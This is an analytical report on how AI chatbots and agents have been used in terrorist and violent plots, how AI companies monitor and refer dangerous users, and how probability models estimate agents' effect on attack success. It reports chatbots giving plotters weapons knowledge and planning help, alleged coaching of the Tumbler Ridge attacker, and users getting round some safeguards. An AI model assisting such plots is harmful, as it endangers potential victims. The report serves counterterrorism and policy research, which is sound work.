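The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has studied operational uses of AI in plots, setting aside the much more common use of AI for propaganda. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses 12 violent plots that AI chatbots assisted. The researchers have identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025.

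Eleven plots in about 22 months across two continents is a small number compared with the 74 plots and attacks that Zoschak and Keneally counted in the United States alone in 2025. The two counts use different definitions, but the gap is so large that plotters must either seldom use AI or seldom be publicly known to have used it, and probably both are true. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* points out that security agencies often do not release details of how a suspect used AI.

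Even public cases can offer very little detail. ICCT begins with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but the details are still secret. The help could have been anything from a full timetable to a few sentences that the teenager never used.

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025, Militant Wire) examines cases from that year. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, AI sped up learning, research and planning, helped plotters picture how an attack might unfold, and guided them step by step in conversation. Inquirer lists attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria in which plotters used AI for planning, surveillance, visualisation and propaganda.

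The surge in plotters using AI is poor evidence that AI made them more dangerous. Chatbots became an everyday product in the same years, and people now ask them questions they would once have typed into a search engine. The number of plots involving AI would have risen even if AI had helped nobody. Better evidence would be a rise in the share of plots that succeed, or plots of a kind that people without AI had seldom managed.

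Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* reports that law enforcement described a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas as the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The article also mentions a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before a deadly attack in February 2026. CSIS cites an Indian charge sheet that reportedly says the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about making a weapon from YouTube and ChatGPT. The charge sheet does not show what ChatGPT added to the videos.

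In an older case, from 2021, British police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* recounts that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth and had discussed the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Chail got companionship from the chatbot rather than knowledge or logistical help, which is more like the approval that the Islamic State's remote planners gave their recruits than like project management.

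| Case | What people used AI for | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, weapons | Identifying, repairing and improving them | Knowledge |
| Boko Haram, operations | Tactics, logistics, size of units, reviews of attacks | Planning, with some advice on coordination |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Help with building a device | Knowledge |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Learning about making a weapon (alleged) | Knowledge |
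| Canada, February 2026 | Consulting ChatGPT before an attack (alleged) | Unclear |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Potential planning of an attack (alleged) | Planning |
| Windsor, 2021 | Discussing the plan with a chatbot companion | Companionship |

No case in the table belongs under execution, because no AI system in these cases contacted a supplier, made a payment, directed an accomplice or kept the project going by itself.

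### Why no violent plot with an agent is on record

ICCT studied how terrorists had used generative AI in operations. Agents would have fallen within that scope, but ICCT describes all 12 plots it covers as supported by chatbots. Boko Haram's units also used AI as a chatbot. One former member quoted by ADF Magazine described typing or speaking a question and getting a detailed answer. *When AI Agents Recruit* treats extremists' use of agents as the next major challenge rather than something they already do.

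Of these studies, only the report by d'Amato and colleagues for NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, is mainly about malicious use of agents. It found a low rate of such use and includes several case studies, but "malicious use" covers much more than violent plots. An earlier version from 2025 also called the rate low and predicted "hypothetical use cases". The May 2026 version predicts future use without calling it hypothetical. Both versions base their forecasts on terrorists' adoption of other technologies, so the firmer wording does not reflect a surge in incidents.

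The absence of such cases is weak evidence that agents would not help. Agents capable of long tasks are very new, while investigations and trials take months or years. The most detailed study mostly covers events in 2024. Some chatbots can now also act as agents, but police may record only that a suspect "used ChatGPT", so an agent that booked a van might appear in a court file as ordinary AI use.

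Still, hackers adopted the same technology quickly. The most likely explanation for the difference is that an agent's failures do a hacker little harm but can end a physical plot. Many violent plots are also too simple to need a project manager. If this explanation is right, violent groups will adopt agents later than hackers did, and will probably start with fraud, translation and other computer work.

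### Will small groups become more dangerous?

Researchers disagree about how attackers' use of AI will develop. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) expects AI to let ever-smaller groups use targeted violence more effectively and from a distance. Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, discloses a commercial interest as co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies. His argument is partly about weapons that can act without an operator, rather than software that does the organising.

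Fishman's best argument is that raising the skill of the least capable is as revolutionary as raising what the best can do. AI has improved excellent programmers, but it has also made mediocre ones good and allowed people who could not program to build software. He thinks it will do the same for violence. Terrorists can also accept cruder tools than an army can, so an open-weight model that anyone can download may be good enough for them.

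CSIS accepts a milder version of this claim. It expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", but doubts that small groups can use AI to replace the trust, money and experience that ambitious operations require. The comparison with programming also has a weakness, because a novice attacker gets far fewer attempts and much worse feedback than a novice programmer.

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, is more concerned with persistence. A study of lone attackers between 1990 and 2012 found that 53% were socially isolated, and Klempner argues that AI can now act as their partner and mentor. A chatbot may also be able to work out why an attempt failed, which matters because each failure adds to the effort, and many people give up. Klempner, who works for an AI safety company called Alice, says that roughly half of would-be attackers drop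 out each time the effort required doubles. That makes the number who carry on inversely proportional to the effort:

people who carry on = constant / effort.

Suppose research is a fifth of the effort in a plot, and a chatbot removes all of it. Under Klempner's rule, cutting the effort to 80% would lead 25% more people to carry on. If an agent also did half of the remaining work, the effort would fall to 40% of the original, and two and a half times as many people would carry on as without AI. These proportions are invented, but they show why an agent could matter much more than a chatbot if the rule were right.

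Little evidence supports the rule's precision. Alice tested whether AI models would give dangerous answers, not whether plotters persisted, and there is almost no data on abandoned plots. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people with AI dropped out about as often as people without it. The rule also counts all effort as equal, but someone may find the errands easy and then become too afraid to continue.

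Klempner uses the same reasoning to defend safeguards on the leading models. If a refusal forces someone to find and set up an open-weight model instead, the extra work may make them give up. That is plausible for an isolated person but less convincing for Boko Haram, whose AI units had the staff and training to switch to another account or platform. ICCT, however, overstates the weakness of safeguards when it says that Juelich's research shows how easily terrorist groups can get round all of them. The study's wording, as quoted by ADF Magazine, is that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards".

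Breaking Defense's article makes the most direct case about logistics, arguing that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks and that better access to information can overcome both. It compares the death tolls of broadly similar attacks. The Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people, while the Boston Marathon bombing killed five by the article's count. The 2015 Paris attacks killed 130 people, and the San Bernardino shooting killed 14. The article attributes these differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist with.

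However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of information. The Paris attackers had a better plan, but most were also returned fighters, and they had a large support network. The Oklahoma City bombers drew on military training, according to the article. Its explanation of why attacks fail also omits detection, the main cause of failure in the plot datasets, though poor logistics may have exposed some of the people who were caught.

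Breaking Defense's scenario about captured weapons is better supported. In it, militants seize unfamiliar equipment and use AI to learn how to operate it. Former Boko Haram members described doing much the same. The group already had the weapon, the fighters and somewhere to practise, and lacked only the knowledge.

### The case against alarm

CSIS argues that terrorist groups are cautious about technology because they lose people, supporters and safe places to operate when they fail. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. A group whose methods already work needs a good reason to spend scarce money on something new. CSIS therefore expects AI to strengthen existing trends, such as violence by individuals and small cells, and calls its likely effects "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

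The argument that attackers are cautious about new methods applies better to new weapons than to advice. A group can keep its usual weapons and still ask a chatbot how to use them better, as Boko Haram did. This takes little effort and no change of method. Some former Boko Haram members said they were open to weapons that could kill on a much larger scale, but the group's use of AI remained conventional. Caution may therefore limit spectacular attacks without doing much to slow the spread of AI use for advice.

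*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* notes that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from newspapers to social media, but have usually preferred cheap and readily available means for their attacks. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks carried out with "a few key strokes on the computer", but there has still been no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. The article argues that such fears divert money and attention from likelier threats, and that public alarm may lead governments to make bad decisions.

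This is a fair criticism of past predictions, but the past is a poorer guide to cyberattacks now that one criminal with agents can attack many companies at once. The article also underestimated how far AI had spread. It cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and attributed this to a lack of operational need. Juelich's study came out about two months later and described Islamic State training that went back to about 2023. Researchers had missed it because groups publicize their propaganda but not their planning.

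This mistake doesn't undermine the article's main conclusion, that AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than giving them new capabilities, and nothing in Juelich's interviews clearly contradicts it. But greater efficiency can still mean killing more people, as with the stronger explosives and fewer losses that former members described.

Broekaert and Clarke also reject what they call the pandemonium narrative. Based on how jihadists adopted and refined earlier technologies, they conclude that AI makes the worst cases considerably worse but the more likely cases only moderately worse. They still ask counterterrorism agencies to watch for rare, extreme events and for the misuse of open-weight models. Broekaert also co-wrote the analysis of the surge in 2025. The two positions are compatible because many more plotters can use AI even if it helps each of them only a little.

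Fishman replies to sceptics that slow adoption proves little. In 2007 he and his colleagues at a US military research centre wondered why al-Qaeda used social media so little. Three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. If violent groups follow a similar path with agents, the current lack of cases would be very weak evidence about 2029. The precedent supports his argument less when it comes to attacks, because social media is a communication technology, and even his critics expect terrorists to adopt those early.

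CSIS and Fishman disagree less than their language suggests. CSIS expects low-skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, and Fishman thinks it is a serious danger for such people to become more competent. They disagree mostly about how much a small improvement would help someone who lacks money, helpers and experience.

On the evidence so far, chatbot advice helps most when a group is already capable. CSIS says that small improvements matter especially where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, which describes Boko Haram. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that wars increase the number of radicalised people with operational experience, and create fragmented conditions in which AI help with coordination would be most valuable. An agent might extend the benefit to lone attackers, who have no staff, by doing the work that Boko Haram's members had to do themselves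 when they used chatbots, but no documented case yet shows this happening.

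## Do agents make a scheme easier or harder to detect?

An AI agent hosted by a company can replace helpers who might reveal a plot, but it also leaves more records that someone might read. Nobody has measured the overall effect. If the plotter would have worked alone anyway, the agent mostly adds to the risk of detection. If it replaces several helpers, it may well reduce that risk, because AI companies have yet to show that they reliably notice dangerous users and warn the police in time.

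### Fewer witnesses and more records

Members of the community, informants and undercover officers give the police most of their first warnings about mass-casualty plots, so replacing a human helper with an agent removes a possible source of warning. The agent's records partly make up for this. A company that hosts a model can log every request and reply, with the time and the account responsible, as Chocron, Gressel and colleagues explain in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026). If the agent buys something, the bank also has a record of the payment, the seller has a record of the order, and a platform may have messages. But each company holds only some of these records, so the seller doesn't know what the agent was told to do and the AI company doesn't know what was delivered.

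A simple calculation shows how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose that each helper would have had a chance t of exposing the plot, that the agent replaces m helpers, and that r is the chance that the AI company's records lead the police to the plot in time. If these chances are independent, the agent makes detection more likely only if

r > 1 − (1 − t)^m.

If each helper has a 10% chance of exposing the plot and the agent replaces three of them, detection becomes more likely only if r, the chance that monitoring the agent exposes the plot, is above 27%. If the agent replaces nobody, any monitoring makes detection more likely. The 10% is invented, but the comparison explains why the same agent could make a lone plotter easier to detect and a group harder to detect.

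The value of r depends on three things going right:

r = (chance that the company notices) × (chance that it then tells the police) × (chance that the police then act in time).

Even if each of these chances is 80%, r is only 51%. Records that nobody reads in time do not stop the attack, though they can still help convict a plotter or identify accomplices, which may deter some people.

### What AI companies monitor and report

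OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for violent users of ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave, and trained staff review the flagged accounts and conversations. The reviewers decide whether the user has broken the rules and might commit violence. OpenAI bans people who use its products to plan violence, and investigates the most worrying cases more thoroughly. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

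This process worked in a Florida case in 2026. A 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May, and police arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. He had also claimed to have bought guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none (박, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, 2026), so it is uncertain whether OpenAI prevented a murder. The police also had the woman as a witness, and she had kept screenshots of his threats.

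OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), it gave no breakdown of the figure, and according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), it gave no earlier figure for comparison. At that rate OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year worldwide, while Zoschak and Keneally counted 74 plots and attacks in the United States in 2025. Many of the referrals probably concern threats to individuals, as in Florida. The number also doesn't show how many referrals were justified or how many dangerous users OpenAI missed. The company plans to start publishing regular reports in early 2027, which could help if they include the outcomes of referrals.

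Less is public about Anthropic's referrals. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year, but banning an account doesn't mean reporting its user to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two conversations that the company voluntarily reported to the police within six weeks, one of them after a user allegedly threatened its chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant who writes critically about chatbots, found no published threshold for either decision.

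Investigators can also ask for records themselves. OpenAI (2025) says it will give user data to a government only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury. Such requests rose steeply in the first half of 2026:

| Type of government request to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-content data, such as account details | 224 | 620 |
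| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

The later figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. The rise shows that the police increasingly treat AI records as evidence. We can learn little from it about detection, because investigators usually request a person's data only when they already suspect them.

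Detection is difficult mostly because there are so many innocent users. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. An automated system that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000 would flag 90 attackers and about 50,000 other people. Only about one flagged account in 560 would belong to an attacker. These numbers are invented, but any company with a very large number of users has a version of this problem. It cannot send every flagged account to the police, so people have to review them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

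Agents might make schemes easier for reviewers to detect. A conversation with a chatbot can consist entirely of anger and fantasy, which many harmless people also express. An agent needs instructions on what to buy, whom to contact and by when, so its log is more likely to show whether someone has started to act. But most errands look ordinary on their own, and reviewers may understand them only from something else the user has written. No company has published figures on how well it detects violent plots from an agent's actions rather than from conversation.

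### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, according to DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account nearly eight months earlier without telling the police.

OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account well before the attack, and staff reviewed it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports OpenAI's confirmation that staff considered reporting the account. Her posts included scenarios of gun violence, according to press reports cited by the Lethbridge Herald (2026). But O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

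Requiring that violence be imminent makes sense for an emergency call but works poorly for a long plot. The police discovered more than half of the jihadist plots in START's data while the plotters were still only communicating their intent, long before most of them could have attacked. A company that waits for signs of an imminent attack before reporting a user may stay silent during the months when the police have usually had their best chance to intervene. A lower threshold would give the police more time, but companies would also report many more people who would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI has argued that an unnecessary police visit can be distressing.

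The ban closed the attacker's account, but nobody outside the company learned that there was a reason to worry. It also did not end her use of ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told the police.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). A call might have prevented them, depending on what the police would have found in the summer of 2025 and what they could lawfully have done about it. The conversations might help settle the question. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner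 to produce documents about the attack.

Media reports in September suggested that ChatGPT had also coached the attacker (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). If the reports are right, the company's safeguards failed in what the chatbot told her as well as in the staff's failure to report.

### What has changed since the attack

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and the company has changed its policy. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. Reviewers can refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a method and a date if there are other signs of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rules. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users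 who return. The test is still an imminent and credible risk, so referrals depend heavily on how reviewers interpret those words.

In October OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, including how the attackers obtained their weapons. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. The company is also working on ending conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence.

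Canada's government has proposed the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34). Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to break off the conversation immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a human-staffed crisis service. Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police and how often they notify them. The bill does not require chatbot companies to notify the police, although later regulations could add measures for such situations. Fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to a summary by the law firm Torys, *Bill C-34* (2026).

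None of this is in force. In early December the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even after it passes, the government would have to set up a new regulator and write detailed rules.

A legal duty to report might not have changed OpenAI's decision in June 2025. Emily Laidlaw, a legal scholar at the University of Calgary, told the Lethbridge Herald that a threshold set by law would probably not differ much from the one OpenAI already had. The disclosure rules could matter more, because outsiders could see for the first time whether companies report at different rates, and why.

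Critics expect the bill to lead to too much reporting. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties and large fines would push companies to monitor more conversations and report more of them to the police. Companies do have this incentive, especially after the British Columbia lawsuit. If they refer thousands of harmless users, the police will find it harder to pick out the dangerous ones.

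European rules focus more on preventing misuse than on reporting it. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the EU's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious use of agents. The voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models sets out much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse.

### Checks on customers, payments and goods

Other defences act on the execution of a scheme rather than the knowledge behind it. They apply when someone tries to pay for or obtain something, and they work much the same whether a person or an agent places the order.

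In most countries, laws much older than AI agents require banks and payment companies to check who their customers are and look for suspicious transactions. An agent still needs a person or company to hold the account, as Andon Labs did for its shop and café. These checks clearly help investigators reconstruct a plot afterwards, but it is much harder to say how many plots they prevent, because abandoned plots seldom appear in the data.

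Licensing limits who may buy certain dangerous goods. EU law, for example, stops the public from buying some chemicals that can be used in explosives unless they have a licence, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. Licensed gun dealers in the United States must run background checks. The evidence that licensing stops plots is mostly indirect. Fear of being traced kept even Aum Shinrikyo, a rich and determined group, away from legitimate suppliers. Controls on materials may also help explain why so few deadly jihadist attacks in the United States involved bombs, but the difficulty of making bombs and the fake ones that undercover officers often supplied could also be reasons.

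Screening covers the order as well as the customer. The best-known example is synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. They also warn that AI-assisted design is putting more strain on screening. Legal requirements for screening vary between countries. It is hard to measure how well screening works against real attackers, because they are rare and hard to identify, so most of the evidence comes from tests.

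An agent's speed can be a disadvantage with wary sellers, because more enquiries mean more chances of being reported. Suppose, hypothetically, that each enquiry about a sensitive product has a 2% chance of leading to a police report. A person who makes five enquiries then has about a 10% chance of being reported, while an agent that makes 50 has about a 64% chance. However, a well-directed agent might make fewer enquiries than a clumsy person.

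These checks also rely on people who know what is normal in their trade. A tip about a video-copying job exposed the Fort Dix plotters, and no licensing rule would have covered that job. Dahl counted the tip as human intelligence, so figures like his cannot show how much formal checks on customers and goods contribute.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

When an agent causes harm, the victim can see what it did but usually not who sent it. Chocron and colleagues illustrate this with the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own tests. The companies identified the source only when they connected their investigations.

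Chocron and colleagues propose a quick way to make that connection. An authorised body, such as a police force, places distinctive information where the agent is likely to read it, for example in a reply to one of its messages. The body then asks AI companies to search their logs for that information within a short period. If a company finds a match, it can identify the account and warn the owner, suspend the account or preserve the evidence for a court. If someone is trying to avoid identification, the body uses information the agent needs for its task, so that removing it would also disrupt the agent's work.

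The method is a research proposal, and no law or industry standard requires companies to support it. In tests with agents that sent messages, browsed websites and carried out cyberattacks, it identified the right session almost every time when the owner was not trying to hide, and it still worked against deliberate attempts to defeat it. The researchers ran these tests themselves and assumed that companies would cooperate. In practice, companies would have to keep suitable logs, agree on who may request a search and protect the privacy of everyone else in those logs.

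Tracing an agent to its owner would help most with online crime and harassment, where victims know that something is wrong. It would do less to uncover a physical plot, because someone has to suspect an agent before asking who owns it, and a seller who receives an ordinary order from a plotter's agent has no reason to be suspicious. But once an investigation has begun, tracing could connect an odd message or enquiry to a name within hours. Investigators now have to gather records from several organisations to make that connection.

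### Open-weight models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer cannot notice a dangerous user, ban the account or call the police. In the earlier calculation, r then falls close to zero, and only the loss of human witnesses remains. The tracing method also doesn't cover agents that run entirely on their owners' computers, but it does cover open-weight models that people use through a hosting company, since such companies also have customer accounts and can keep logs.

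Open-weight models are still weaker than the best closed ones, but the gap is short. Barry estimated that in October 2026 they were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to METR's time horizons, which have been doubling about every 3.6 months, the best open-weight models would have horizons between a quarter and a third as long as those of the best closed models. When the best closed model could finish a task that takes a person a working week, the best open-weight model could finish one that takes ten to 13 hours. This is a rough guide, because the lag may be different for errands and organisation.

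Monitoring by AI companies therefore protects against misuse of each new ability for roughly half a year, or less if an older model is good enough for the job. Banks, sellers and the police can still use that time to prepare if someone tells them what the new models can do.

The outside checks do not depend on which model the agent uses. A plotter with an open-weight model still needs a payment account and a seller willing to fill the order, and must pass any licence check or screening that applies to the goods. Accomplices can still reveal the scheme. The agent's records may also survive on the plotter's own computer, though the police can't use records kept there as an early warning.

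## How much would lower execution barriers change the odds of success?

An AI agent that handled logistics well could double a difficult scheme's chance of success and still leave that chance below 2%. The number of successful attacks might rise to much more or much less than double, depending on how many people try and how many of them the police catch. Simple probability models show how these effects combine, but researchers have measured few of the inputs.

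### Multiplying the steps

A step-chain model treats a scheme as a series of steps that must all succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used one to compare powerful organisations with weak individuals as possible sources of a biological attack. If success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, the chance of completing the scheme is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

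where n is the number of steps and each p is the chance of getting through one of them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scheme has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If four of the steps are logistical, such as ordering supplies or keeping to a timetable, and an agent raises the chance of success on each of those to 95%, the overall chance becomes 0.8^6 × 0.95^4, or about 21%.

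If one of the other six steps is instead a hands-on task that only 5% of people manage, the same agent still doubles the chance of success, but only from about 0.7% to 1.3%. The headline "AI doubles the risk" would be accurate in both cases, but nearly 99 in 100 attempts at the harder scheme would still fail.

Even a perfect agent can only do so much. If it raised all four logistical steps to 100%, it would multiply the chance of success by 1/0.8^4, or about 2.4. In general, the most an agent can multiply the chance by is

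1 / (chance of getting through the logistics without an agent).

This limit is much higher for people who organise badly. Someone with a 30% chance of success at each of the four steps completes them all less than 1% of the time, and an agent that raised the chance at each step to 95% would make that person about 100 times as likely to succeed.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the research organisation GovAI, tried to estimate what share of technically capable attackers would also get through the operational side, which includes obtaining supplies, setting up premises and avoiding the police. There are no direct data, so Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded (78%). Of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured or killed the target (6%). If the heists are the better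 comparison, a perfect agent could raise the chance of success by less than a third. If the assassination plots are the better comparison, it could raise the chance 16-fold, although better project management would not have got most of those plotters past the bodyguards.

### Strong groups and weak individuals

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that a few potential attackers are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that more powerful attackers have a better chance of succeeding at every step. They found that if an attack happened, the attacker would probably be a powerful one. But as the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source of an attack.

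Suppose one organisation has a 90% chance of completing each step of a scheme, and 10,000 individuals each have a 30% chance. If the scheme has ten steps, the organisation has a 35% chance of success, and the expected number of successes among all the individuals is only 0.06. If it has five steps, the organisation's chance rises to 59%, and the expected number of successes among the individuals rises to 24.

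Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) apply this result to AI in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* and argue that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. This holds if those steps become almost certain to succeed. If an agent handled four of the ten steps perfectly, six would remain, and the 10,000 individuals could expect about seven successes.

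However, one very hard step can cancel this effect. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. If each individual had only a one in 10,000 chance of completing one of the remaining six steps, the expected number of successes would fall from seven to about 0.002. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the most destructive biological weapons involve such a step, which only attackers with large resources could complete and which AI does not make easier. Montague also describes Sandberg and Nelson as concluding that weak attackers are the main danger, but in their abstract they conclude this only for short chains.

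These results suggest that agents would change the threat most in schemes that are long but contain no exceptionally hard step. Many cyberattacks and some frauds fit that description, but schemes that require rare practical skill do not.

### Adding the risk of detection

So far the model leaves out detection, the leading cause of failure in the plot datasets. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a way to add it. Grimes wanted to know whether enormous alleged conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret, and assumed that each person involved has a small chance per year of giving the secret away. A simplified version of the formula for the chance that a plot stays secret is

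S = e^(−λ × N × t),

where N is the number of people who know about the plot, t is its length in years and λ is the rate at which each person exposes it. The overall chance of success is then P × S.

Grimes's own estimates of the leak rate are far too low for terrorist plots. They come from three scandals that insiders exposed, including the US surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. The estimates range from about four to 245 leaks per million people per year. At the highest rate, five plotters would have about a 0.1% chance of being exposed in a year. Grimes deliberately chose figures that favoured the conspirators and left out the possibility that outsiders might investigate.

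Arrest records give a more realistic rate. Righetti cites research on terrorists in the United States which found that lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest, while groups averaged 370. About 80% of the lone attackers and 50% of the groups lasted more than a year. A rate of 0.2 per person per year roughly fits both percentages, since it gives one person an 82% chance of lasting a year and a group of three a 55% chance. Righetti notes that it is unclear how active these people were during that time.

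The table applies this rate to the invented ten-step scheme, without the very hard step:

| Who is involved | Length | Chance of completing the steps | Chance of staying secret | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no agent | 1 year | 11% | 55% | 5.9% |
| One person, no agent | 1 year | 11% | 82% | 8.8% |
| One person with an agent | 6 months | 21% | 90% | 19.3% |
| One person with an agent and five recruits | 1 year | 21% | 30% | 6.4% |

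An agent that replaces two accomplices and halves the length of the plot raises the chance of success from 5.9% to 19.3%. If it instead finds five recruits for someone who would otherwise have worked alone, the chance falls from 8.8% to 6.4%, even though the logistics go much better. At this rate of exposure, adding about three and a half person-years of shared knowledge cancels the agent's contribution.

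In a 2016 *Correction*, Grimes fixed an error that had made the risk of exposure appear to fall over time as conspirators left or died. The chance that someone has already exposed a plot cannot fall over time. Replacing an accomplice with an agent does not make that person forget the plan, so agents reduce the risk of exposure by limiting how many people learn about the plan in the first place.

The table leaves out the agent's own records, which would raise the rate of exposure if an AI company monitored them well.

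### More attempts

An agent could increase the total harm without making any one attempt likely to succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate risk from four factors:

expected harm = (number of attackers) × (attempts by each) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (harm from each success).

Suppose 150 people attempt the scheme with the 5% hands-on step. Ignoring detection, the expected number of successes is one. If agents double both each person's chance of success and the number of people who try, the expected number rises to four, while about 296 of the 300 attempts would still fail.

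Agents could double the number of attempts by halving the effort required, if Klempner is right that half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles. Righetti arrived at much the same rule from a small set of past plots and a survey of experts and experienced forecasters, then checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. The typical survey respondent expected people to give up faster than the rule implies on very long projects, with about 1% of those who put in a month still going after two years, rather than 4%.

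If people who attempt a harmful scheme only because an agent can help are less committed than others who attempt one, attempts will rise faster than successes, and the police will have more people to arrest.

When more people try and each has a better chance, the two effects multiply. In Righetti's model of attacks by individuals, a tenfold rise in one large group's technical success increased expected harm less than fivefold, because other obstacles limited the effect. Making people in that group about 30 times as likely to try increased expected harm less than 17-fold. Both changes together increased it more than 50-fold.

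Murray, Quarks and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models of cyberattacks. AI increased the estimated risk in seven, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase across the nine. They based these results on the judgements of cybersecurity experts and of AI models imitating experts, and they advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Where the assumptions fail

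Someone who succeeds at one step of a real scheme is more likely to succeed at the others, because a competent person tends to do well at all of them. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations and is therefore probably better than average at the eleventh. Treating the steps as independent makes success look too unlikely.

The step-chain model can also overstate how much an agent helps. Suppose that half of all plotters have a 95% chance at each of the ten steps and the other half have 65%. The average chance per step is still 80%, but 31% of plotters now complete the scheme instead of 11%, and nearly all of them are from the competent half. An agent that raises the four logistical steps to 95% does nothing for the competent plotters and makes the others more than four times as likely to succeed. The share of all plotters who succeed rises only from 31% to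 33%. The model's doubling of the success rate therefore depends on few plotters already being well organised.

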